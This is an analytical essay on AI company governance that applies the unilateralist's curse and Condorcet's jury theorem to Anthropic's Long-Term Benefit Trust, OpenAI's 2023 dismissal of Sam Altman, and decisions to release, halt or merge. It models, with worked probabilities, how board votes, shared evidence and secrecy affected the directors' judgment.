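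Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works by choosing directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and a majority later. It now elects four of seven. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed days before the company sold shares to the public, states that the Trust can generally also remove these directors and describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The trustees choose their own successors. One of their five seats was empty when Anthropic went public, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

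Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

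Accounts differ on whether the Trust can stop a particular decision. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine article, states that it can. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post based on the company's charter before the share sale, describes a narrower power. The Trust receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and can presumably then act through the directors it elects. Anthropic likewise describes the Trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and leadership. The Trust's power over a release is therefore probably indirect, whereas OpenAI's committee can halt one itself.

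### Four decisions

The six conditions give different answers for different uses of a board's authority:

| Condition | Dismissing a chief executive | Releasing a model | Halting a release | Merging with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents can act | No | Yes, one board per company | Yes, several bodies in one company | Yes, each side can refuse |
| One agent is enough | Yes, but there is only one | Yes | Yes, for that company's model | Only to block it |
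| Errors partly independent | Not relevant | Partly | Less so where the same people serve on both bodies | Probably |
| Common aim | Probably | Only in part | More than for a release | Doubtful |
| Same value whoever acts | Not relevant | Only in part | Yes | Yes |
| No correction for being the outlier | Not relevant | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Likely bias** | None from the curse | Too many releases | Too few releases by that company | Too few mergers |

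The dismissal column describes the prior board, the six directors in office on 17 November 2023. Today the decision would ordinarily fall to the board of OpenAI's for-profit company, but the Foundation could replace directors who refused to dismiss a chief executive, so either body could bring about a dismissal. If the two bodies decided independently, the chance of a mistaken dismissal in the model would rise from 16 to 29 per cent. The real increase is much smaller because the boards overlap, and people who sit on both would mostly make the same mistake on each.

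The prior board could dismiss Altman on its own, but it needed others to cooperate to run OpenAI without him. Microsoft supplied the computing power and the employees did the work. If the initiative was "OpenAI under a new chief executive", the board could begin it and others could spoil it, which they did within five days. Any bias from this structure worked against the dismissal. This is an imperfect spoiler case because the people who resisted had jobs and money at stake as well as opinions about the mission.

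Releasing a model comes closest to the original curse, although three of the conditions need care. One is that the initiative's value should not depend on who undertakes it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for releasing such a model. Another company might release the same capability with weaker safeguards and do more damage. The curse still applies, but the harm depends on both the number of companies and how careful the most optimistic one is.

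The unilateralist's curse also assumes that the actors share a common aim. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that its board may weigh the wider effects of deploying a system alongside stockholders' financial interests, so those interests still count. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* repeats a report in The Atlantic that OpenAI launched ChatGPT less from confidence in its benefits than from fear that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot. That describes a race, in which every company may privately agree that a release is harmful and still go ahead because it expects a rival to do so anyway. The curse instead requires an honest mistake about the value of the release. Both problems make harmful releases more likely and are hard to tell apart from outside, but more humility about one's own estimate would fix only the curse.

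The model also assumes that the agents able to act are as likely to underestimate an initiative as to overestimate it. One reason to doubt this, which Bostrom and colleagues mention when discussing who should vote on an initiative, is that some agents could have developed the ability to undertake it but never did because they thought it was a bad idea. Most people who thought advanced AI too dangerous to build do not run companies that build it. The boards that can release a powerful model may therefore share a favourable view of doing so, in which case the figures for unbiased agents are too low.

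Inside the company, management, the board and the Safety and Security Committee can each block a model's release, which makes this a spoiler case. If each were independently wrong 16 per cent of the time, a harmful model would get past all three less than 1 per cent of the time, but they would block a beneficial one about 40 per cent of the time. Whether that much blocking is a fault depends on the stakes. The calculation gives a missed benefit the same weight as an equal harm, but a company that fears a catastrophe from one bad release may reasonably accept the lost benefits.

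A halt has much less effect outside the company. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The decision kept one model from the public but bound no other company. A capability is kept from the public only if every company able to release it holds back.

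The prior board had a more drastic version of the same power, since it could halt OpenAI's work on AGI. Less than two months before the dismissal, Platformer's interviewer asked Toner on stage whether she would use it, and she did not answer. A halt would have left OpenAI's rivals free to continue. Companies that want to slow down face the same difficulty. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing in October 2026 that the company would not pace its development alone, although on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

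The proposed merger with Anthropic is the clearest case in which a board with formal authority could not act alone. After dismissing Altman, the directors approached Amodei about combining the two companies, and he declined to discuss it. OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, gave them some basis for the idea, because it commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Nobody had established that Anthropic met that description in November 2023, but joining forces with a rival was consistent with OpenAI's mission.

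A merger needs both sides to agree, so the more pessimistic side decides. If a merger would do good (a value of +1), the chance that at least one side wrongly refuses is 29 per cent. If it would do equal harm, the chance that both wrongly agree is about 2.5 per cent. Amodei's refusal may have been sound, and he may have been considering his own company's interests, in which case the model would not apply. Either way, the four directors could not have imposed a merger as they had imposed the dismissal.

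The obstacles are greater now. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of a change of control, according to Not For Private Gain. Anthropic's pre-sale charter required notice to the Trust before a majority of the company's shares changed hands, as loops reports, and the founders hold a majority of the general shareholder vote. The attorneys general also required OpenAI's company to adopt the Charter as its guiding principles, but the Charter's promise to assist a rival is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

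### Is a lone decider's "curse" only a mistake?

A critic could say that the theory adds nothing to the Altman case if the board was the only decision-maker (N = 1), because "curse" would then be just another word for a mistake.

The critic is right about the word. If dismissing Altman was wrong, the fault lay in the directors' evidence, their reasoning or the way they carried out the decision. Calling the result a case of the unilateralist's curse would be empty and also misleading, because it implies that others had faced the same choice and held back, when nobody else had that choice. Microsoft didn't dismiss Altman, but this is no evidence that it thought well of him, since it never had the power to dismiss him.

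The number of deciders affects what a careful board should do. An agent in a group of four who could each act alone should go ahead only if it estimates the initiative's value at 1 or more. A lone decider who used that threshold would undertake fewer harmful initiatives, but would carry out a worthwhile one, with a value of +1, only 50 per cent of the time instead of 84 per cent. Its average gain would fall from 0.28 to 0.22. A board with sole power over a decision still has good reasons to check its evidence, but it has no reason to trust its conclusion less merely because nobody else has acted.

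A board deciding whether to release a model has reason to consider what its rivals have done. If three rivals have the same capability and have withheld it because they think it too dangerous, their restraint is evidence about the danger, and the board should demand a stronger case for release. The board has as much legal authority over its own model as the prior board had over Altman's job, but that authority does not make the rivals' judgment any less informative.

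## What the votes of a small board add

Only OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman, so the curse did not make a mistaken dismissal more likely. But the 16 per cent chance of a mistake applies to one person judging alone, and Altman lost his job because four people agreed he should. A vote can make a group much more reliable than any of its members, provided they do not all make the same mistake.

### Why a majority can beat one person

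In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that choose by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. He showed that if each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 84 per cent of the time, as in the standard example, the majority is right 93 per cent of the time in a group of three and 97 per cent in a group of five.

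Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse as the obverse of this theorem, because a larger group makes the average estimate more accurate but the highest estimate less accurate. Their second norm is therefore that agents in a unilateralist situation should press for a majority vote among those able to act, and accept the result. A majority vote in effect follows the median estimate, so an extreme opinion carries no extra weight. A director who thinks a dismissal will save the company has the same single vote as a colleague who thinks it slightly better than doing nothing.

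Condorcet's result can hold for real groups that don't fully meet his assumptions. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues note that members need only be right more than half the time on average, and that the result still holds with some correlation between votes.

People who never discuss a case may still not judge it independently. They can make the same mistake because they heard the same witness or share the same habits of thought, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this may be true of every courtroom and many expert panels, because all the members judge a single body of evidence. If twelve jurors believe the same lying witness, counting their votes will not expose the lie. Their shared error is the part of their misjudgment that has a common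 cause.

### Four votes out of six

The prior board had six directors and needed four votes. Suppose that dismissing the chief executive would be a mistake, with a true value of −1, and that each director independently has a probability p of 0.16 of favouring it. The chance that at least four do so is:

P = 15p^4(1 − p)^2 + 6p^5(1 − p) + p^6

There are 15 ways to choose four supporters from six directors and six ways to choose five. The risk is about 0.7 per cent, less than a twentieth of the risk when one person decides.

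Now suppose that the directors share some of their error. Let s be the proportion of the error's variance, the usual measure of spread, that has a common cause. Each director's error is then:

√s × C + √(1 − s) × U

C is the same for every director and U is separate for each, and both follow the standard normal distribution. Each director is exactly as accurate as before. If s is one half, the chance that a given director favours the mistaken dismissal is F(C − 1.41). This is small for most values of C. But about 8 per cent of the time C is 1.41 or more, and every director is then at least as likely as not to favour the dismissal. Averaging over all values of C gives the middle row:

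| Proportion of error variance shared | Chance that a mistaken dismissal passes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Half | 7% |
| All | 16% |

In the bottom row the vote adds nothing, because six people are repeating one judgment.

Deference to a colleague has a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which members copy an "opinion leader" with some probability. If one of the six directors is the leader, and the other five each copy that person half the time and otherwise judge independently, a mistaken dismissal passes about 10 per cent of the time.

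Directors may also vote alike because they have pooled their judgments. If six directors with independent errors averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would all support the same decision. They would wrongly dismiss a chief executive about 0.7 per cent of the time, no more often than under the four-vote rule. They would carry out a dismissal that was as beneficial as the wrongful one was harmful 99 per cent of the time, instead of 95. Agreement among the four directors is therefore weak evidence of shared error, and examining where they got their information is more useful.

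### The memo and its main source

A good deal of it came from Sutskever. He wrote a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), the memo was 52 pages long, and he prepared it at the board's request. In an October 2025 deposition, he recalled that the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, after Sutskever had discussed his concerns with the outside directors. He sent the memo to those three directors but kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

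Sutskever testified that most of the memo's screenshots, and perhaps all of them, came from Murati. Some of the memo's other claims also depended on her, including the claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, citing a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has said that "fired" would be the wrong word because Altman agreed immediately.

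A more serious claim concerned GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviews models before release. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about taking the model to the panel. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He said in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel, and that he had only thought he knew whether Altman supported a review.

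The memo suggested several people for the directors to interview. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up, and he recalled no discussion of it with the other directors. Asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said it had not occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He also said he had since learned that first-hand knowledge is important and that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation.

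The memo may still have been accurate. Murati stood by its central themes under oath in 2026. Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman undermined her and pitted executives against each other. Murati also said that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety panel, and that she did not think he was telling the truth. She had asked Kwon about it, and his account differed from Altman's, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). So Murati had checked this allegation before it reached the directors, though she was also its source.

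Some of Murati's criticisms were also much older than the memo. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from September 2022 in which she complained of constant panic and changing priorities. She apparently shared it with Altman. She is therefore unlikely to have invented her complaints to help remove him.

Murati was only one witness, however honest she was. If she had misread Altman's behaviour, everyone who relied on the memo would have tended to misread it the same way. Sutskever may have added an error of his own, because he already thought the board should dismiss Altman, and someone collecting examples of dishonesty will naturally pass over occasions when the person was honest. Reuters reports that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence. If so, he probably started before the directors asked for any.

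Someone could also believe everything Murati reported and still oppose the dismissal. She testified that her concerns were entirely about management, and within days of the dismissal she was working to bring Altman back. Screenshots could help the memo's readers judge whether its examples were true, but not whether OpenAI would be better off without Altman, which they also had to decide.

### What the directors knew for themselves

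The outside directors had reasons for distrust that did not come from Murati. McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight as well as the complaints of senior executives (Bay City News, 2026). Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal (Fortune, 2026). But by Field's account, she also testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

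The launch of ChatGPT is the clearest example of something the outside directors knew at first hand. Toner testified that they learned of it from social media, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), so they didn't need screenshots to know that Altman had not told them. But they still had to judge why he hadn't. The model behind ChatGPT had been available to developers since March 2022, and people at OpenAI reportedly did not expect the launch to attract much attention, so Altman may have thought it too minor to mention.

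Similarly, Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund is undisputed, but people disagree about how much it matters. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in his name because this was the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Even so, a board might reasonably expect its chief executive to disclose it.

It is harder to tell whether Toner's complaint about inaccurate information on safety processes was independent of Murati's evidence. The directors would have heard Altman's statements from him, but they needed someone else, or the company's records, to learn that the statements were wrong. The example in the memo came through Murati, so the safety complaints may overlap with her evidence, though the complaints about ChatGPT and the fund probably do not.

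McCauley was as well placed as anyone to assess one piece of evidence. In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and Altman then tried to get her off the board. McCauley testified that he misrepresented her view of Toner to another director, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She knew what she had wanted and could compare it with the other director's account of what Altman had said. Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection of events.

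Perhaps no single incident seemed serious enough to justify firing Altman. Toner said in an interview, quoted in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), that Altman could always offer an innocent-sounding explanation, but that after years of this all four directors had concluded that they could not believe him. Repeated incidents are better evidence than one, because a separate innocent explanation must be true for each. But once people start to distrust someone, they may read each new incident less generously.

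These first-hand grounds made the outside directors less dependent on Murati, but their judgments were still not fully independent. By Toner's account, all three learned about ChatGPT in the same way, so they drew on the same incident. The four who dismissed Altman were hardly a faction, though. Sutskever testified that he had little contact with Toner or McCauley outside board meetings. He thought Toner's paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her from the board. Given that disagreement, it is less likely that they reached the same view of Altman simply by copying one another.

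Some of the shared error may have been about how employees would react, rather than about Altman's honesty. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. If the other three directors assumed the same, all four overestimated how well OpenAI would cope without Altman, and a vote among them could not correct the error.

Nobody can measure how much error the directors shared, but both extremes in the table seem wrong because the directors had a major source in common and also had evidence of their own. The middle row, at 7 per cent, is a better guide to the protection their vote gave than the 0.7 per cent for independent errors. A 7 per cent risk is still less than half the risk with one person deciding.

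### Waiting for a majority

In the model, the board's fall from nine directors to six during 2023 did not make a mistaken dismissal more likely. If directors' errors are independent, a board needing five votes out of nine and one needing four out of six would each approve a mistaken dismissal about 0.7 per cent of the time. The smaller board is slightly less likely to approve a justified dismissal, doing so 95 per cent of the time instead of 99.

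What mattered was who remained, because the departures left the four directors with a majority.

Sutskever had noticed the same thing. OpenAI's lawyer read him a sentence from a Wall Street Journal article that described him as waiting for a time when the "board dynamics" would allow Altman's replacement. He agreed, and explained that he had been waiting for a majority that was not obviously friendly with Altman. Departures for different reasons had produced one. Asked how long he had planned to propose the removal, he rejected the word "planning" because removing Altman had not been feasible before. He had been considering it for at least a year, which he confirmed at the trial, according to Reuters.

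He described considering the idea for a year or more and waiting for a suitable board. That is slightly different from spending a year waiting to carry out a plan, and he did not say that he had arranged anyone's departure.

A supporter who can wait and choose when to raise a proposal may get several attempts at a majority, which can weaken the protection a vote provides. If twelve successive boards of six, each with entirely new members and independent errors, considered the same mistaken dismissal, the chance that at least one would approve it is about 8 per cent. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, with successive boards in place of separate agents.

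A real board keeps most of its members from one month to the next, and most of them keep their opinions. Suppose a board of nine votes on a mistaken dismissal, three directors leave at random, and the other six vote again without changing their views. The chance that the dismissal passes at least once is 1.1 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for two unrelated boards. If all three who leave oppose the dismissal, the chance rises to 4 per cent, because any four supporters among the original nine are then enough. Nobody has established how Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd would have voted.

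New evidence can outweigh this effect. If another year of observation halved each director's typical error, and the errors remained independent, the chance that four out of six would approve a mistaken dismissal would fall from 0.7 per cent to about one in 260,000. The benefit depends on balanced evidence, because a year spent collecting only signs of dishonesty could make the directors more confident but no more accurate.

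Whether it was reasonable to wait also depends on why the earlier board was friendly to Altman. If some directors would have protected him whatever he did, their departure left a smaller, less biased board that was better able to judge him. If they were friendly because they knew him well and had good reason to trust him, the board lost information that might have prevented a mistake.

### Stricter rules and larger boards

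An obvious response is to require more votes. This prevents mistaken dismissals but also blocks justified ones, here given a true value of +1:

| Votes needed | Mistaken dismissal passes, errors independent | Justified dismissal passes, errors independent | Mistaken dismissal passes, half of error variance shared | Justified dismissal passes, half of error variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of six | 0.7% | 95% | 7% | 86% |
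| Five of six | 0.05% | 76% | 3% | 75% |
| All six | 0.002% | 35% | 1% | 55% |

If directors err independently, requiring a fifth vote removes a risk of unjustified dismissal that is already below 1 per cent, but it also blocks about one in five justified dismissals that would otherwise have passed. Requiring unanimity blocks most of them, because any one director can then prevent the dismissal. Unanimity blocks fewer justified dismissals when directors tend to make the same errors, because they then also tend to be right at the same time.

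The table treats all six directors as impartial, which makes every one of these rules look better than it is. Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote for the dismissal, so in practice all four of the other directors had to agree. Field reports that all four signed the document dismissing Altman on 16 November. If two directors are certain to vote against and the other four make independent errors, a mistaken dismissal passes less than 0.1 per cent of the time and a justified one only 50 per cent. If the four share half their error variance, the figures rise to 2 and 63 per cent. A rule requiring five votes would have let Altman and Brockman block any attempt to remove either of them.

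A larger board is another possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the mathematical research on group size, which covers voting bodies in general, not company boards. Extra members help to outvote individual mistakes, but they can lower the average quality of judgment. If three directors are each right 84 per cent of the time, their majority is right 93 per cent of the time. Adding two directors who are each right 75 per cent of the time raises this to 95 per cent, but adding two who are each right only 60 per cent of the time lowers it to 90 per cent.

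The directors' knowledge of the subject therefore matters as well as their number. Bay City News reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was worried when the board changed after Altman's return, because the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced.

Shared error also limits what a larger board can achieve. If directors shared half their error variance, a board of thousands voting by simple majority would still approve the mistaken dismissal about 8 per cent of the time. If the evidence is so misleading that each director is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding directors makes the majority less reliable. The majority would be right 35 per cent of the time on a board of three and 27 per cent of the time on a board of nine.

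More varied evidence avoids the trade-off of a stricter voting rule. Suppose half the variance in six directors' errors comes from a source they share. Under the four-vote rule, giving each director a separate source that is no more accurate cuts mistaken dismissals from 7 per cent to 0.7 per cent and raises justified ones from 86 per cent to 95 per cent. Keeping the shared source and requiring a fifth vote would cut mistaken dismissals only to 3 per cent and would block more of the justified ones. Asking Lightcap and Kwon for their own accounts would have been a modest step towards more varied evidence.

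## Deciding without consulting

One reason to consult people before a decision is to gather evidence, which the board could have done by asking Lightcap and Kwon for their accounts. Another is to obtain their consent, which gives them a say even if they know nothing new. A third is to learn how they will react, because a sound decision may fail if the people who must carry it out refuse.

To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues mainly recommend exchanging evidence, which they describe as a first line of defence. If that doesn't settle the disagreement, they suggest a vote among the agents able to act. This is a narrow form of consent, because it leaves out people who will be affected but can't act.

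Only the board could dismiss Altman, so the unilateralist's curse gave the directors no special reason to consult anyone about dismissing him. But they still needed good evidence, and they needed to know how the staff and Microsoft would react, because they could make OpenAI unworkable under a new chief executive.

### Who knew, and when

In *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live coverage of the trial, Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report Toner's testimony that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. She has also said that two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman. The directors then spent weeks discussing what to do and told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever sent his memo using a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak.

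The document that the four directors signed on 16 November also named Murati interim chief executive. Others learned of the decision in this order:

| Who | When they learned |
|---|---|
| Murati | The night of 16 November, by Brockman's account |
| Altman | Noon on 17 November, on the call in which Sutskever fired him |
| Brockman | Shortly afterwards, on a separate call |
| Microsoft's chief executive | About a minute before the public |
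| Other executives | Shortly after Brockman, by his account |
| Staff and other investors | From the announcement or soon after it |

Toner confirmed in her testimony that the directors had consulted others very little. Field and Lopatto (2026), in another instalment of *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, report that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give his side. The directors did not look at either man's personnel file or seek input from Microsoft, other investors or customers.

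Altman testified that he told the directors during the call that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop it (Lopatto and Field, 2026, in a later instalment of *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). He was hardly impartial, but the announcement did cause chaos.

### The case for secrecy

The directors thought a warning would let Altman prevent the decision. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner said in 2024 that Altman would have fought the board as soon as he suspected what it was considering, and would have stopped it before it could fire him.

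The number of votes needed supports them, because in practice the dismissal required all four directors other than Altman and Brockman. Suppose a warning had given Altman a 20 per cent chance of winning over each of the four, independently of the rest. The chance of all four holding firm would then have been only 41 per cent. If one had changed sides, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have kept his job.

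Altman had also tried to change the board's membership before. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes Toner's testimony that Altman emailed the directors in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo should probably step down. D'Angelo's company sold a product that used language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. But the directors had already agreed that a conflict became unacceptable only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, which D'Angelo's company was not. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise OpenAI more actively.

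The attempt to remove Toner in October may have come close to succeeding. Altman misreported McCauley's view to Sutskever, who at one point supported removing Toner. Altman and Sutskever would have had the four votes they needed if Brockman and McCauley had joined them. As the outside directors saw it, a false report about one colleague's opinion could have led to another's removal, and they had reason to fear that the next attempt would succeed.

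Enlarging the board might have made their majority safer, but they had already tried to add directors. They had considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled, generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead, and contributed significantly to a deadlock.

An open inquiry would also have had practical problems. Altman was the board's main source of information about the company, so ordinary questions about his conduct would have gone through him. Witnesses might also have said less if they expected him to find out. Toner has said that people at OpenAI feared retaliation, and Sutskever, in his memo, accused Altman of retaliating subtly after Murati gave him critical feedback.

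This is a strong case for keeping the vote secret, but it is partly circular. The directors kept their inquiry secret because they believed Altman was deceptive, but his honesty was the subject of the inquiry. If they had misjudged him, they would also have overestimated the need for secrecy, and secrecy would have made the mistake harder to discover.

The directors' own experience of Altman's efforts to remove board members makes the argument less circular, because it shows that he was willing to fight for control of the board. It doesn't show that the memo's claims were true.

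The directors feared being talked out of the decision, and they gave Altman no warning. This kept him from pressuring or misleading a wavering director, which they were right to guard against. It also kept him from changing a director's mind by showing that an accusation was false, which hearing from the accused is supposed to allow.

It is hard to say how much a hearing would have changed. Altman had already answered questions about some of the complaints. For example, D'Angelo started an email exchange that included Altman, and the directors learned from it that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said at the trial that he held the fund because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone with equity would have faced tax problems. A hearing would probably have been most useful for the claims in Sutskever's memo, which Altman had not seen.

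### What they could have done quietly

Critics of the board point out that the discussions went on for weeks without Altman finding out, so the directors had time to investigate in confidence, obtain signed statements or prepare a successor. Sutskever partly agreed, testifying that the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

A handful of people kept the secret during those weeks, but a larger group might not have. Anyone who knew could have told Altman, whatever the others wanted, so the secret was itself subject to the unilateralist's curse. If each new person had a 5 per cent chance of telling him, independently of the rest, the risk of a leak would have been about 10 per cent with two new people, 26 per cent with six and 64 per cent with twenty. The case for each alternative therefore depends partly on how many new people it would have brought in.

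The directors could have checked some claims without revealing why they were asking. A board responsible for safety can reasonably ask whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the deployment safety board and request the records. The directors could also have asked Kwon what he had advised about the model without telling him that Altman's job was at stake. Kwon might have guessed the reason or mentioned the question to Altman, but a routine question about one model would have revealed much less than a general inquiry into Altman's honesty.

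Interviews about Altman's treatment of his executives would have been riskier. The memo named several possible witnesses, including Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Altman and Murati. Six such interviews would have carried the 26 per cent risk in the example, or more if some of the six were loyal to Altman. Interviewing one or two eyewitnesses would have been a reasonable compromise.

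Signed statements from Sutskever and Murati would have added very little risk. Sutskever was a director. Murati had supplied most of the memo's screenshots, and Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished document.

Asking Murati to sign a statement would also have tested her support. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that, despite her complaints, she wanted Altman to remain chief executive. According to Field, Toner complained that after the dismissal Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that she had influenced the decision. If Murati had refused to sign in early November, the directors would have known that one of their main witnesses did not share their conclusion. She might then have warned Altman, but the directors would have to trust her anyway, since they planned to put her in charge.

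The same applies to preparing a successor. If Brockman is right about when Murati found out, she had less than a day to prepare to run the company. Asking her a week earlier would not have let anyone new into the secret. Approaching outsiders would have been much riskier, because anyone who turned the job down would have had little reason to keep quiet. But the directors could at least have listed candidates without contacting them.

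Microsoft would have been the hardest to tell safely, because if Nadella had known before the vote, he could have warned Altman or threatened to withhold computing power. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella testified that someone on the board should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, notes that the board had no obligation to consult investors, but that failing to win their support did not help the company.

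The danger was smaller once the four had signed. If the document took effect on signing, Altman could have stopped the dismissal only by persuading directors to reverse their decision. Calling Nadella that evening could still have led to a difficult night, but it would have given Microsoft several hours to prepare instead of a minute.

The directors could also have heard Altman's side without letting him block the vote. Under the bylaws, they could have removed him and Brockman from the board first and postponed the decision about Altman's job. The remaining four directors would then have held every seat, and three votes would have been enough to dismiss him. Before voting, they could have put him on leave, shown him the accusations and listened to his reply.

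A hearing would have become public almost at once, and Altman's supporters would have campaigned for him while the directors were still deciding. But the directors faced a campaign anyway. McCauley testified that after the firing they heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Bay City News. A hearing would have let the directors find any mistakes in their evidence before committing themselves. It might also have answered Murati's complaint that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted", which Robertson and colleagues quote from her testimony.

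### An imagined vote

None of these measures settles whose opinion should have counted. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents who cannot talk to each other should each imagine a majority vote among everyone able to undertake the initiative, and act only if the vote would favour it. This removes the bias if all the agents predict the result correctly, and should still help if they predict it badly, provided the most enthusiastic agents realise that they are unusually enthusiastic.

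Applied strictly, the rule would have done nothing here. The board was the only agent able to dismiss Altman, and an imagined vote with one voter simply repeats that voter's opinion. The rule becomes a real test only if other people have a vote, and the result then depends on who they are:

| Voters | Probable result on 16 November |
|---|---|
| The six directors | Four to two for dismissal |
| Senior executives | Against |
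| The roughly 770 employees | Against, by a large majority |
| The public | Unknown |

How the executives would have voted is less certain than it looks. McCauley spoke of complaints from senior leaders, and several of those leaders might have welcomed a change. But Sutskever is the only executive known to have wanted Altman dismissed, and Murati's testimony shows that someone could complain about Altman at length and still want him to stay. Sutskever recalled that after the dismissal, executives told the directors OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned.

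The letter that nearly all employees signed after the dismissal is the best guide to how they would have voted before it, though it probably exaggerates their support for Altman. More would have voted for dismissal in a secret ballot if they had seen the evidence. But the result would have changed only if nearly half of those who signed had voted that way.

OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, so the public has the broadest claim to be heard. But most people in November 2023 knew little about how OpenAI worked and had no basis for an opinion about Altman's candour. The directors could not have checked their judgment by imagining a public that shared their knowledge and cared only about the mission. To predict how such voters would decide, the directors would have had to work out whether the dismissal would serve the mission. That was the question they started with, and their answer would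 have contained the same errors.

People who agreed about the facts could still have disagreed about the mission. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong at the time. An imagined public would have to settle that disagreement before voting.

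Bostrom and colleagues recognise that the answer can depend on who votes. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decision-making on Vietnam. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do more harm than good, so a vote among them would have gone against it. The American public and opponents of the war abroad might have voted for publication, but they did not have access to the documents. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that including such outsiders in the vote might avoid the conclusion that Ellsberg was wrong.

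Adding voters would probably have turned Ellsberg's "no" into a "yes", whereas adding OpenAI's staff turns the directors' "yes" into a "no". A decision-maker who can guess how each group would vote could therefore choose the group that gives the answer they want. The reference group, meaning the people whose judgments ought to count, works as a check only if it is fixed before anyone knows how they would vote.

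Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three agents who could act are in favour of acting, but almost all of the millions of people affected are against it. They say that it might seem odd to let the three decide. This is an argument for consulting OpenAI's employees, whose jobs depended on the company.

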